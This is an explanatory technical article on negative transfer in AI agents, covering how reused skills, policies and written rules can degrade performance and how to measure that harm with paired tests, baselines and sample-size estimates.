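# Negative transfer in AI agents: how reused skills do harm and how to prevent it

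## What negative transfer is and how agents reuse skills

Negative transfer occurs when something learned on an earlier task makes performance on a new task worse than it would otherwise have been. The idea comes from the psychology of learning, and machine-learning researchers later applied it to trained models. It now also applies to AI agents, which are systems that choose actions over many steps to complete a task. Agents often benefit from reusing trained networks, control policies and written instructions, because working out every task from scratch is slow and error-prone.

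*Not All Skills Help* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case of the harm. An agent running on the language model GPT-5.1 had to buy a coffee grinder in AppWorld, a simulation of nine consumer apps including Amazon, Venmo and Spotify. The grinder had to fit a countertop space of 6.3 by 6.3 inches and come from a seller rated 4.5 or higher. The agent's instructions included about a hundred short rules distilled from earlier tasks, and it failed to respect the size limit. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to two rules irrelevant to the purchase, one about verifying playback on Spotify and one about checking the side effects of calls to an app. A masking method had flagged both rules as likely to hurt performance on similar tasks. When the researchers hid them, the agent bought a suitable grinder.

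This is one task, and the evidence against the Spotify rule in general is weak. Its average effect over 15 development tasks was −0.067, on a scale where −1 means the rule turned every success into a failure, and the estimate for any single task has a standard deviation of up to 0.29.

### What counts as negative transfer

A skill is anything an agent learned on earlier tasks and keeps for reuse: a trained policy, the weights of a neural network, or a written or coded procedure. The source is the task or environment where the agent learned the skill, and the target is the task or environment where the agent reuses it. For the Spotify rule, the source was presumably a task in the music app, and the target was the purchase on Amazon.

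To tell whether a reused skill does harm, we compare the agent's performance on the target with the no-skill baseline, its performance there without the skill. The skill's marginal effect is performance with the skill minus that baseline, all else equal. Negative transfer is a marginal effect below zero. Wang and colleagues tested a GPT-5.1 agent on AppWorld's harder test set of 417 tasks. It completed 52.5% with no skill library and 49.9% with a library from an existing curation method, a marginal effect of −2.6 percentage points, or about eleven tasks.

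Reused skills can also help a lot. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 13.3% of a set of easy real-world robot tasks on its own, and at 70.0% with skills that a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had produced. Another experiment in the paper shows why the definition needs "all else equal". Agents that could choose up to three relevant skills did better on the first attempt than agents with a single skill from the same task, by 5.0 to 12.5 points depending on the model. But the number of skills changed along with their content, so the experiment doesn't show that skills from other tasks caused the gain.

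Whether a library does harm also depends on what it is compared with. The coffee-grinder agent failed with no rules at all because it filtered the dimensions wrongly. It also failed with the full library, so the library did no harm on that task compared with having no rules. But the agent succeeded when two rules were removed from the library, so the full library did harm compared with the smaller one. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures the effect of the whole library and the second measures the effect of those two rules.

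### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists studied transfer long before anyone trained neural networks. In their encyclopaedia article *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) use the term negative transfer for cases where learning in one context damages performance in another. In their example, people learn a second language faster if they speak a related one, but they also carry over its word order and approximate the new sounds with those of their native tongue. Early in the twentieth century, Thorndike and Woodworth tested whether one sort of learning improved another and mostly found that it did not. Thorndike concluded that transfer depends on "identical elements" in the two performances.

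Perkins and Salomon thought negative transfer was a minor worry for education because learners correct for it with experience. This is less reassuring for someone running an agent with a library of written rules, because a rule doesn't change until a person or program edits it. Perkins and Salomon also warned that "near" and "far" transfer are intuitive notions with no strict measure of closeness. Much of the machine-learning work on choosing what to reuse is an attempt to supply such a measure.

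The usual starting point in machine learning is *To Transfer or Not To Transfer* by Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005). They trained a classifier to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation, using 3,966 examples from 21 people, eight in a military exercise and 13 in an academic setting. The target was one person, with 2 to 32 training examples, and the source was other people's data. The method built separate models for source and target but drew the parameters of both from a common distribution, so the models started out similar but could diverge where the data differed. Source data from similar people helped, but with dissimilar people the classifier did worse than one trained on the target's few examples alone. This happened for many pairs, even though the method was designed to avoid it. Both the benefit and the harm shrank as the amount of target data grew.

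Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, credit that paper with discovering the effect. The credit is probably misplaced. Bozinovski (2020), in *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976*, recounts his own experiments of 1976 to 1981, in which a network learned to classify images of letters after training on something else. He counted transfer as negative when the second task needed a longer teaching sequence than it would have needed with no earlier learning. His model of the simplest case, two patterns and two classes, shows where the extra work comes from. For the network to classify pattern 1 correctly, it must hold that

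a₁₁p₁ − a₁₂p₂ > w₁ − r₁

Here p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of times the teacher presents each pattern, a₁₁ is the overlap of pattern 1 with itself, and a₁₂ is its overlap with pattern 2. The right-hand side contains the outputs for pattern 1 that remain from the first task, w₁ for the wrong class and r₁ for the right one. If the first task left a larger output for the wrong class, the right-hand side is positive and the teacher has to present pattern 1 more often to overcome it, whereas fewer presentations are enough if the right class has the larger output. A matching condition holds for pattern 2.

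Later work made transfer a field of its own. In *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, Pratt used the weights of a source network to speed up learning on a related target, with a measure of how useful each part of the source network was likely to be. In *Transfer Learning*, Torrey and Shavlik extended the survey literature to reinforcement learning, including negative transfer. Zhang and colleagues survey about fifty methods against negative transfer, but mainly for classifiers whose source and target share the same classes. An agent has an additional problem because each action changes the situation in which it must choose the next one.

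### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state (for a robot, say, its position and speed), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is just a number. The environment then moves to a new state. The rule by which it does so, often a probabilistic one, is the environment's dynamics. A policy is a rule that maps the agent's situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over time. Usually later rewards count for less:

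G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ, the discount factor, between 0 and 1. Two tasks may share their states and actions and still differ in rewards or dynamics. A robot that learned to brake on a dry floor will apply the same force on a wet one and slide past the mark, although nothing in its policy has changed.

### Three forms of stored skill

An agent can keep what it learned in its parameters or outside them. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes training, which changes the parameters, from memory, which can store records or skills for later use without changing them. A skill can be a set of network weights, a whole policy, or text or code that a language model reads.

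Weight reuse starts training on the target from the values learned on the source instead of random ones. The network therefore starts out responding to the features that mattered on the source. This shortens training if those features also matter on the target. Otherwise, training has to undo them first, as in Bozinovski's inequality, and a limited training run may end before it has. If the engineer freezes part of the network to preserve what it learned, training cannot remove any unsuitable features there.

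A stored policy affects the agent through its actions. The agent may run the policy unchanged or use it for one part of a longer task. This does harm when the policy's actions no longer have the consequences they had where it was learned. Gao and colleagues give the example of a motion that is feasible for one robot arm and out of reach for another. An agent can also use an old policy as a guide while it trains a new one. This can do harm in a less obvious way, because the old policy determines which states the agent visits and so which experience it learns from. A poor guide can keep the agent away from the part of the environment where the reward is.

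Skills stored as text or code work differently again. A large language model produces its output from a context, the text in front of it at that moment, and a written skill becomes part of that text. Wang and colleagues put the skill library into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the task. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, but every step the agent takes then depends partly on the added text. An irrelevant rule can therefore draw the agent away from a requirement of the task, as with the grinder. It can also waste steps. AppWorld agents had 40 steps per task, and rules written for multi-step purchases led them to use all 40 on tasks that needed a single action. Stored code may also call an app whose interface has changed since the code was written.

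Written skills can move between models without retraining. *EvoSkill* (2026) keeps each skill as a self-contained folder with instructions and the conditions that should trigger it. A skill about persisting with a search, developed on the SealQA question set, raised the score on another set, BrowseComp, by 5.3 percentage points with no changes. But moving a skill to a new model also changes the target, and this can do harm. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave four weaker models skill libraries that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had generated by three different methods. Libraries from two of the methods transferred well or reasonably well, but those from the third, AutoSkill, left the models scoring below their no-skill baseline.

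### The life of a stored skill

A written skill can begin as a trajectory, the record of what an agent observed and did while attempting a task. A person can also write a skill directly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as more precise but slow to scale. Many automated systems filter the trajectories first. For example, Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps the successful ones.

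Extraction turns trajectories into a procedure, normally by having a language model summarise them. The summary has to drop most of the detail, possibly including the reason the procedure worked. A rule such as "check the result after every change" sounds sensible anywhere, but whether it justifies the extra steps depends on the task. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) warns of skills that "look fluent but transfer poorly", and adds that skills drawn from flawed experience may inherit its biases or unsafe shortcuts.

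The agent then stores the result in a skill library. Zhou and colleagues describe a complete entry as a main instruction document, supporting resources such as scripts or reference texts, and the conditions under which the skill applies. Many systems omit some of these parts. The libraries that Wang and colleagues tested on AppWorld held between 71 and 126 skills, few enough for an agent to load all of them. Public collections are much larger. Zhou and colleagues list one with more than 700,000 skills, too many for any agent to read before each task.

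So the agent must retrieve a few, and most systems do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a task, produced by a model trained so that texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out the lists' lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for lists at right angles. A similarity score is any number like this that is used to guess from likeness whether reuse will help. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (2026) uses a typical retrieval rule, which takes the five highest-scoring skills that meet a threshold of 0.3.

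Such a score measures closeness of subject, which differs from applicability, or whether using the skill in the present situation would help. Wang and colleagues found a rule about verifying the contents of a list that was close in meaning to the task of looking up one record but made the agent worse at that task by adding needless checks. Much of the work on preventing negative transfer tries to judge applicability more accurately. Some of it concerns source selection, which means choosing which earlier task, model or policy to reuse for a target. Some concerns gates, which are rules that allow or block a skill based on stated evidence.

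Loading adds the retrieved skill to the model's context, and during execution the agent acts on it, correctly or not. The grinder agent went wrong during execution because the system had loaded all of its rules. In general, errors at one stage carry over into later ones. Zhou and colleagues note that an incomplete skill is harder to retrieve and that a weak retrieval signal can activate an unsuitable procedure.

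### Forgetting, and skills that were bad from the start

Negative transfer is easy to confuse with forgetting, in which learning a new task damages performance on old ones. Suppose a robot learns to open drawers and then trains on doors. It is negative transfer if the drawer training makes the robot slower to learn doors, and forgetting if the door training leaves it unable to open drawers. The same training run can produce both. This kind of forgetting happens when new learning overwrites old skills, so it affects agents that store their skills in network weights. Adding a text file to a skill library leaves the other files intact, but the new file can still interfere with them when the agent loads them together.

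A skill may also have been bad from the start. If an agent distils a rule from a lucky success, the rule may be useless even on the task it came from. This still counts as negative transfer if it lowers performance on a target task, because the definition above covers any cause, and Zhang and colleagues list poor source data among the factors behind negative transfer. An agent should discard a rule that fails everywhere, but it can keep one that works on its source task if it limits where the rule is used. Comparing performance on the source task with and without the skill shows which kind it is. *OpenSkill* attributes the AutoSkill result to skills too tightly coupled to Opus 4.6, the model that generated them. That explanation works only if the skills help Opus 4.6 itself. If they do not, they were already poor before they were moved to a weaker model.

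## Measuring whether a reused skill helped or harmed

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned the definition of negative transfer into a formula for trained models, the negative transfer gap:

gap = R(A(S, T)) − R(A(∅, T))

A is a learning algorithm, S is the source data, and T is the target data. R is the expected error on the target of the model that A produces, and ∅ means that A received no source data. A positive gap means negative transfer. The gap measures errors and the marginal effect measures successes, so they have opposite signs. For example, a gap of +3 points is a marginal effect of −3 points.

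### Why harm depends on the baseline

The same algorithm appears in both terms. Wang, Dai and colleagues considered two looser definitions and rejected them. The first compares the best result any algorithm can get using the source data to the best result any can get without it. Negative transfer would then be impossible, because an algorithm can always ignore the source data. The second compares a particular algorithm that has the source data to the best possible algorithm that lacks it. Nobody could measure this, because nobody knows the best possible algorithm. Under this definition, a weak algorithm's poor results would also count as negative transfer even if it never used the source data.

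The same source data can help one algorithm and hurt another. In one experiment, the source was photographs of house numbers and the target was handwritten digits. To degrade the source, the researchers gave each photograph a 70% chance of added noise and, independently, a 70% chance of a random label. Using this source lowered the accuracy of the algorithm ADDA by 12.2 points and raised that of GTA by 6.8. Without the source, their accuracies were almost equal, at 75.4% and 74.4%, so the difference came from how each algorithm used the source.

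Harm also depends on how much the agent could have learned from the target alone. In another experiment, a third algorithm, DANN, learned to recognise 31 kinds of object in photographs from one camera, using product photographs from Amazon as the source. The damage to the source stayed the same throughout, and only the share of target training images that had labels varied.

| Target images with labels | Accuracy with source | Accuracy without source | Gap (points) |
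|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.3% | 4.1% | −17.2 |
| 10% | 49.6% | 50.8% | +1.2 |
| 30% | 70.2% | 79.1% | +8.9 |
| 50% | 70.6% | 89.4% | +18.8 |

With no labels, the target-only model performed roughly at chance, so even a badly damaged source helped. With half the images labelled, using the same source gave a score almost 19 points lower than the target-only model's, because the labels had made the target-only model much better while the source stayed the same.

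On Rosenstein and colleagues' meeting-invitation data, the harm shrank as target data grew, probably because their source and target models could diverge, whereas DANN keeps training on every source label at full weight. This is consistent with a bound that Wu and He (2020) prove in *Continuous Transfer Learning with Label-informed Distribution Alignment*. The extra error from using the source is at most 2(1 − α)Md, where α is the weight training puts on the target, M is the largest possible loss on one example, and d measures the distance between source and target. The bound falls to zero as α approaches 1, but an algorithm benefits only if it shifts its weight to the target.

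For agents that use written skills, a better base model has much the same effect as more target data, because it raises the no-skill baseline. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) reports that 58 production skills, tested in 947 paired cases, raised a composite score by 0.21 on average. As the underlying model improved, however, total scores could rise while the skills' contribution shrank. An unchanged skill that helped an older model may therefore lower the performance of a newer one, so a model upgrade calls for a new no-skill run.

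### Agents that go on learning

A reinforcement-learning agent continues to train after it receives a skill, so the marginal effect can change during training. Researchers therefore use several measures. Early performance, or jumpstart, is how well the agent does before it has trained on the target. Final performance is the level at which learning flattens out. Time to threshold is the number of training samples the agent needs to reach a chosen reward, and total reward is the area under the learning curve. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, put such measures into one framework and define relative transfer performance at evaluation t as

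τₜ = ρₜ(with transfer) − ρₜ(from scratch)

where ρ is whichever measure the researcher has chosen. With average return as ρ, τ is the marginal effect at each point on the learning curve.

These measures can disagree. Take an invented agent whose old policy gives it a good start and then keeps it close to habits that limit its score:

| Training steps | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 |
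|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from scratch | 0 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 85 | 90 |
| Return with the old policy | 30 | 45 | 55 | 60 | 62 | 62 |
| τ | +30 | +35 | +15 | −10 | −23 | −28 |

The jumpstart is +30 and the final difference is −28. If the threshold is a return of 50, the agent with the old policy reaches it by the evaluation at 200,000 steps and the other agent by 300,000. If the threshold is 80, the agent with the old policy never reaches it. The area under the curve, in units of 100,000 steps, is 268 with the old policy and 250 without it, so the skill appears to have helped overall. But if both agents stay at their final returns for another 100,000 steps, the areas become 330 and 340, and the skill appears to have done harm. An engineer should therefore use this policy if the agent can train for only 200,000 steps, but not if the robot will run for years. Evaluators have to base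 the measure on how long the agent will train and work, and they should choose it before anyone sees the curves.

Alam and colleagues found cases of harm with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained a policy on the standard robot and then continued training it on altered versions. On the version closest to the original, continued training beat both learning from scratch and their own transfer method. It did worse than learning from scratch on two versions with stiffer joints and on one that rewarded running the other way.

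Their comparison of REPAINT, an existing transfer method, with an agent that learned from scratch is harder to interpret. REPAINT mostly scored lower, but it builds on the learning algorithm PPO, while the other agent used SAC, which tends to score higher on these tasks. The shortfall may therefore have nothing to do with transfer. Showing negative transfer in REPAINT would require comparing it with a PPO agent trained from scratch.

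### Forward and backward transfer

When an agent meets tasks one after another, experience can have effects in both directions. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on a later task, and backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier one. Hu, Long and Wang (2026), in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, define them for an agent that learns task A and then task B:

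forward transfer = success on B after learning A then B − success on B after learning only B

backward transfer = success on A after learning A then B − success on A after learning only A

Negative backward transfer, or forgetting, occurs when learning a new task makes an agent worse at an earlier one. It can happen even when the agent keeps its experience as text in an external memory. In BabyAI, a simulated grid world, an agent that stored complete records of its attempts lost 4 points on its first task after learning a second one, probably because it retrieved some of the new records in place of the old ones.

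The baseline for forward transfer is an agent with memories of task B alone, which can perform very differently from the no-skill baseline. In one BabyAI test, the agent stored short lessons as separate entries. It found the requested object in 32% of cases with lessons from task B alone and in 47% with lessons from an earlier task as well, a forward transfer of +15 points. With no memory, it succeeded in 49%. The earlier lessons mostly offset the harm from the task B lessons, but the agent still did slightly worse than without any lessons. A report of positive forward transfer should therefore give the no-memory result alongside it.

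### Breaking solved cases and failing on hard ones

An average also doesn't show which tasks the skill affects. Hu and colleagues split the test cases by whether the agent solves them without memory, then measure its success on each group with memory. A drop among the cases it solved without memory means that reuse made the agent fail tasks it could already do. Lower success among the other cases means that the reused experience helped less where the agent needed it, or crowded out something more useful.

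The two changes, weighted by the size of each group, add up to the total. In BabyAI, the agent without memory solved 49 of 100 object-finding cases. Adding complete records from an earlier task, compared with having records from the same task only, lowered success by 2.0 points on those 49 and by 12.7 points on the other 51:

0.49 × (−2.0) + 0.51 × (−12.7) ≈ −7.5 points

So nearly all of the loss occurred on hard cases, as it did when Hu and colleagues ran the same comparison on household tasks. When a skill makes an agent fail cases it could otherwise solve, the remedy is to not use the skill on those cases. That would do little for the agent here, which needs better guidance on the cases it cannot solve.

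The split is less reliable when it is based on one run per case. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. One run will put about half the tasks in the solved group, and a second run with nothing changed will fail about half of those. If someone had added a skill between the runs, they might conclude that it caused those failures. Hu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing two memory conditions on the same groups, so the sorting error affects both. They also leave out the result for one hard group because it contained only five cases.

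### Why success with a skill proves little

Many agents learn from a record of what they did and whether it worked, but this record normally contains only runs with the skill being evaluated. To measure how misleading this can be, Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), gave GPT-5.6 Terra 240 questions in logic and medical calculation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant written skill in the context and once without it.

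| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the skill | 204 | 23 |
| Wrong with the skill | 7 | 6 |

In the terms of *Skill Following* (2026), by Cho and Park, the 23 are helpful flips and the 7 are harmful flips. A record of runs with the skill contains only the table's row totals, and gives a success rate of

(204 + 23) / 240 = 227 / 240 = 94.6%

The model answered 204 of those 227 questions correctly without the skill, so the skill helped less than it seems. A skill with no effect would have scored 211 out of 240, or 87.9%.

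The paired score uses both runs. Each question counts 1 if only the run with the skill was correct, 0 if only the run without it was correct, and ½ if the two runs agreed:

(23 × 1 + 7 × 0 + 210 × ½) / 240 = 128 / 240 = 0.533

A score of 0.5 means that helpful and harmful flips balance, so this skill's score of 0.53 means it helped slightly on average. Because the ties contribute the same amount whatever the skill does, the score equals ½ + ½ × (23 − 7)/240, where (23 − 7)/240, or +6.7 points, is the marginal effect. The success rate exceeds the paired score by half the difference between the two kinds of tie, ½ × (204 − 6)/240 = 0.41, and the skill has no influence on that amount. An agent that usually succeeds anyway will therefore show a high success rate for almost any skill it uses. Guo and colleagues tested a controller that decides whether to load a skill. It loaded one on 99.4% of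 new questions when it used successes alone and on 26.3% when it used paired results, with 91.3% of answers correct in both cases.

Comparing tasks where the agent chose to retrieve a skill with tasks where it did not is no better, because the two groups can differ in difficulty. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate skills, discusses such a case from *Skill Following*. Agents did better on the tasks where they retrieved a skill than on those where they did not, but they did worse on the retrieval tasks than in paired runs of the same tasks without skills.

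Pairing the runs doesn't fully solve this problem if the analyst then keeps only the tasks where retrieval happened. In Zhang's counterexample, a fair coin toss decides whether each run succeeds, the skill does nothing, and the agent retrieves it in exactly the runs that succeed. Those runs have a 100% success rate, while independent runs without the skill succeed half the time, so the skill seems to add 50 percentage points. The comparison should cover all the tasks, or a group chosen before the runs began.

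### A paired test

A fair test runs an agent on the same target tasks with and without the skill, keeping the model, prompt, tools, step limit and grader fixed. The skill should not have been written from those tasks. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, built skill libraries from an agent's failures on two office-work benchmarks and then reran the same benchmarks with the libraries, so some of the gains they measured may not carry over to new tasks.

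Tank and Nama's study makes a good case for a third test arm, in which the agent sees only the skills' descriptions. In many systems, the names and descriptions of all skills stay in the prompt, and the agent opens a skill's full text only when it chooses to. In one task, an agent gave the correct answer, 37.7%, without a library but answered 38.8% with each of three different libraries, even though it opened no skills. Tank and Nama therefore recommend testing with no library, with descriptions only, and with descriptions plus full skills.

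The grader needs checking too, because it can mark a correct answer wrong when a skill changes the answer's form. In one spreadsheet task, the runs with and without skills both produced correct formulas, but the run with skills used a function that the grading software couldn't calculate. It scored 0 of 9 cells, while the run without skills scored 9 of 9. On the spreadsheet benchmark, Tank and Nama traced 32 of 243 apparent regressions to this fault.

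Each arm should run several times on each task. Guo and colleagues found 12 tasks on which an unsuitable skill turned a right answer into a wrong one, and on rerunning them only 6 of the harms persisted. But a handful of repeats is not enough to say which tasks a skill harms. Zhang considers two identical arms that each succeed half the time and run three times per task. The number of successes in an arm is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, so the arms tie with probability

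(1² + 3² + 3² + 1²) / 64 = 20/64

The remaining 44/64 splits equally, so the arm with the skill does worse on 22/64 of the tasks, or about 34%. Counting those tasks as harmed would lead a researcher to report that a skill with no effect harms a third of all tasks, and adding more tasks would only make that false figure more precise. The average over all tasks avoids this error because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. For claims about single tasks, Zhang suggests computing a confidence interval for each task, then reporting the share of tasks that the researcher can be confident the skill made worse and the share that it possibly made worse. None of the studies in the review reported either share.

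Results should also be reported by task type, with the types fixed in advance. In a second set of 240 questions from Guo and colleagues, a controller that loaded the skill 95% of the time got 202 right, against 197 with no skills. The net gain of 5 came from 14 more correct answers in logic (138 against 124 of 160) and 9 fewer in medical calculation (64 against 73 of 80). The sensible decision is to keep the logic skills and stop loading the medical ones, but the total alone doesn't show that.

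Finally, the test should record tokens, time and tool calls in each arm, since most of what a skill does may be to add expense. In the main experiment by Guo and colleagues, loading the skill on every question raised the average from 856 tokens to 1,823. When both arms are right or both are wrong, they score the relative saving as

g = ⅓ × Σ (C₀ − C₁) / max(1, C₀)

where C₀ and C₁ are the costs without and with the skill, and the sum runs over tokens, latency and calls. They count a tie as costly if g is below −0.05. The equal weights are arbitrary, and the questions involved no tool calls, so a third of the score was always zero. Reporting the three costs separately is simpler and easier to check.

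Evaluators who record cost can also compare the agent with skills to a plain agent given the same budget. Zhang describes a study of web agents by Hajimiri and colleagues in which the gains from added skills and memory often vanished once the plain agent could take 15 steps instead of 10. The gains still count for someone who would install the skills as they are, but spending the same money on letting the agent work longer might have helped as much.

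### How many tasks the test needs

In a paired test with one run per arm, each task contributes +1 if it is a helpful flip, −1 if it is a harmful flip and 0 otherwise. Let d be the share of tasks that flip in either direction and δ the size of the true marginal effect. The variance of a single contribution is d − δ², so the standard error of the average over n tasks is √((d − δ²)/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives

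n ≈ 7.84 × (d − δ²) / δ²

The answer depends heavily on d, the share of questions that flip. Guo and colleagues saw 30 flips in 240 questions (12.5%), while Tank and Nama saw 32 in one set of 94 questions about financial documents (34%).

| Loss to detect | Tasks needed if 12.5% flip | Tasks needed if 34% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 2,440 | 6,660 |
| 3 points | 1,080 | 2,960 |
| 5 points | 380 | 1,060 |
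| 10 points | 90 | 260 |

These figures are minimums if many of the tasks share a skill, because such tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Repeating each task reduces the number of tasks needed to the extent that the flips are due to chance, but it increases the total number of runs. For example, 1,080 tasks with three runs in each of two arms require 6,480 runs.

Many tests are much smaller than this. One of Tank and Nama's libraries turned 30 failures into successes and 23 successes into failures on 392 spreadsheet tasks, a gain of 1.8 points with a p-value of 0.41. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take about 3,300 tasks. The 95% confidence interval, from −1.9 to +5.4 points, is more useful here than the p-value. An operator who could tolerate a loss of 2 points might reasonably accept this library, but one who could tolerate only 1 point would have to test further.

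## How often reused skills harm language-model agents

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues, compares how language-model agents perform with and without skills. It covers 150 combinations of a model that writes a skill, a model that uses it, and a type of work. Most skills helped, but in 37 combinations (25%), agents performed worse than they did without the skill.

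### Losses in five types of work

The tests covered household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), software repair (SWE-bench Verified), web search (SEAL-0) and tool calling (BFCL-v4). Six models served as users: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each user first attempted training tasks. Every model then wrote skills from each user's record of successes and failures, except Qwen3.5-9B, which could not reliably follow the writing procedure. Each writer noted up to three lessons per attempt, merged the notes in groups of ten, and condensed them into one text of at most 3,000 characters. The user then attempted new tasks from the same domain, three times with that text in its system prompt and three times without it.

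| Type of work | Average change (points) | Pairings with a loss, of 30 | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | +0.5 | 14 (47%) | 3.5 |
| Spreadsheets | +3.6 | 4 (13%) | 3.5 |
| Software repair | +2.1 | 4 (13%) | 1.6 |
| Web search | +2.3 | 10 (33%) | 5.7 |
| Tool calling | +2.9 | 5 (17%) | 4.3 |

The median loss was 2 points. By the calculation in the previous section, reliably detecting a loss of that size takes more than 2,000 tasks. These test sets had a few hundred each, so some of the 37 losses are probably due to chance. Skills helped on average, so more pairings have a true effect slightly above zero than slightly below it. Random error therefore makes more small gains look like losses than small losses look like gains, and the true share of harmful pairings is probably somewhat under 25%.

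The household losses are harder to dismiss as chance. Flash-Lite and the two Qwen models each did worse with four of the five skills they received. Each model's five results share one baseline, so a baseline that was high by chance could produce several losses, but this would have to happen for all three models.

Stronger models were not always harmed by fewer skills. GPT-5.4 did worse with only 1 of the 25 skills it received. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with 9, although it scored highest without skills on household tasks and web search. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, did worse with 11.

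The gains also shrank when Huang and colleagues repeated part of the spreadsheet test in Claude Code and Codex, two commercial harnesses. A harness is the software that runs a model and supplies its tools and skills. Over 12 pairings, with models up to Claude Opus 4.6, skills added only 0.4 points on average. Skills lowered the score in four pairings, in one of them by 5.5 points.

### Why a strong model can write a weak skill

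The model that does a task best does not always write the most useful skills for it. On spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 had the highest score without skills, 37.2%, but the skills it wrote added the least, 1.7 points on average. Flash-Lite scored only 25.0% without skills, but its skills added 5.9 points. Across all five domains, skills by Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-mini each added 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 1.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Small models did not always write better skills, though, since those by Qwen3.5-35B added only 1.3 points.

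Two spreadsheet skills given to GPT-5.4 show how specific instructions can make one skill more helpful than another. The skill written by Flash-Lite raised GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points. It included a warning that the test environment doesn't calculate formulas, so the agent should compute each value in Python and write it into the cell. It also included an instruction to delete rows from the bottom up, so that a deletion doesn't shift the rows still to be processed. The skill that GPT-5.4 wrote for itself raised its score by 4.3 points. It consisted of sensible advice such as "resolve the contract before coding", with no warning that formulas would fail.

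Part of Flash-Lite's advantage is knowledge of how the benchmark grades answers. Someone who opens the finished file in Excel would see the formulas calculated, and might well prefer them to fixed values. The writing instructions may also have put GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage. They called for high-level patterns that were as broad as possible, without error messages or calls to particular interfaces, and a model that followed them closely would have left out much of the useful detail. The study did not test this explanation.

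A skill's effect also depends on the attempts it was written from. GPT-5.4-mini wrote one spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4's attempts and another from Qwen3.5-9B's. The first helped all six agents that used it, by 1.8 to 9.5 points, while the second lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points. In a separate experiment, skills written only from failed attempts were the worst, though on household tasks the best skills came from mostly failed attempts with some successes.

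Finally, the model using a skill has to be able to carry out its advice. Spreadsheet skills led Qwen3.5-9B to edit the workbook in place instead of rewriting whole tables. This preserved the workbook's structure but required more complicated code, and the model made more mistakes writing it.

### Predicting which skills will help

Reading a skill is a poor way to judge how well it will work. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 151 pairs of skills, each pair written for the same user and domain, and asked which would work better. It was right 46.4% of the time overall, but only 15.8% of the time when the skills differed by 5 points or more, so in those pairs it usually chose the worse skill. Presenting the same content as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or prose made no detectable difference to how well it worked.

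To find what did matter, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 17 pairs with large gaps in performance, then checked the features it named against the measured results and kept three. Useful skills tended to explain why agents fail, give steps that name particular objects and tools, and forbid specific harmful actions. When GPT-5.4 judged the 151 pairs again by these criteria, it was right 73.8% of the time. But the criteria came from the same set of results, so they would probably be less accurate on new skills. The choice of three is also slightly arbitrary, because two of the rejected features predicted performance almost as well.

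The criteria then became a guideline for skill writers. Skills written with the guideline beat those written without it in all nine pairings (three users in each of three domains), by 1.55 points on average. An alternative guideline, which GPT-5.4 wrote without seeing any results, called for qualities such as clarity, completeness and generality. It lowered the average by 0.59 points.

The paper also claims that the guideline substantially reduces negative transfer, and here the evidence is thinner. Only two of the nine original skills did harm, and both pairings stayed below the baseline:

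| Pairing | No skill | Original skill | Skill written with the guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, household tasks | 57.2% | 53.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, spreadsheets | 37.5% | 33.2% | 36.8% |

The Gemini result depends on the baseline. In the paper's main results, the same model scores 35.8% without a skill, and the guided skill improves on that by 0.9 points. The guideline takes almost no effort to adopt, but a skill written with it still needs to be compared with a no-skill baseline.

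### Skills that experts choose and skills that agents write

Gains are much larger when people supply the skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 model-harness combinations on 87 professional tasks, from flood analysis to cybersecurity, with three runs per task in each condition. Curated skills, which experts had written or selected, raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

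This gain of 16.6 points came from skills in the top quarter by quality, and reviewers rejected any task on which skills made no measurable difference. An operator who installs an average skill for an ordinary task should expect a smaller gain.

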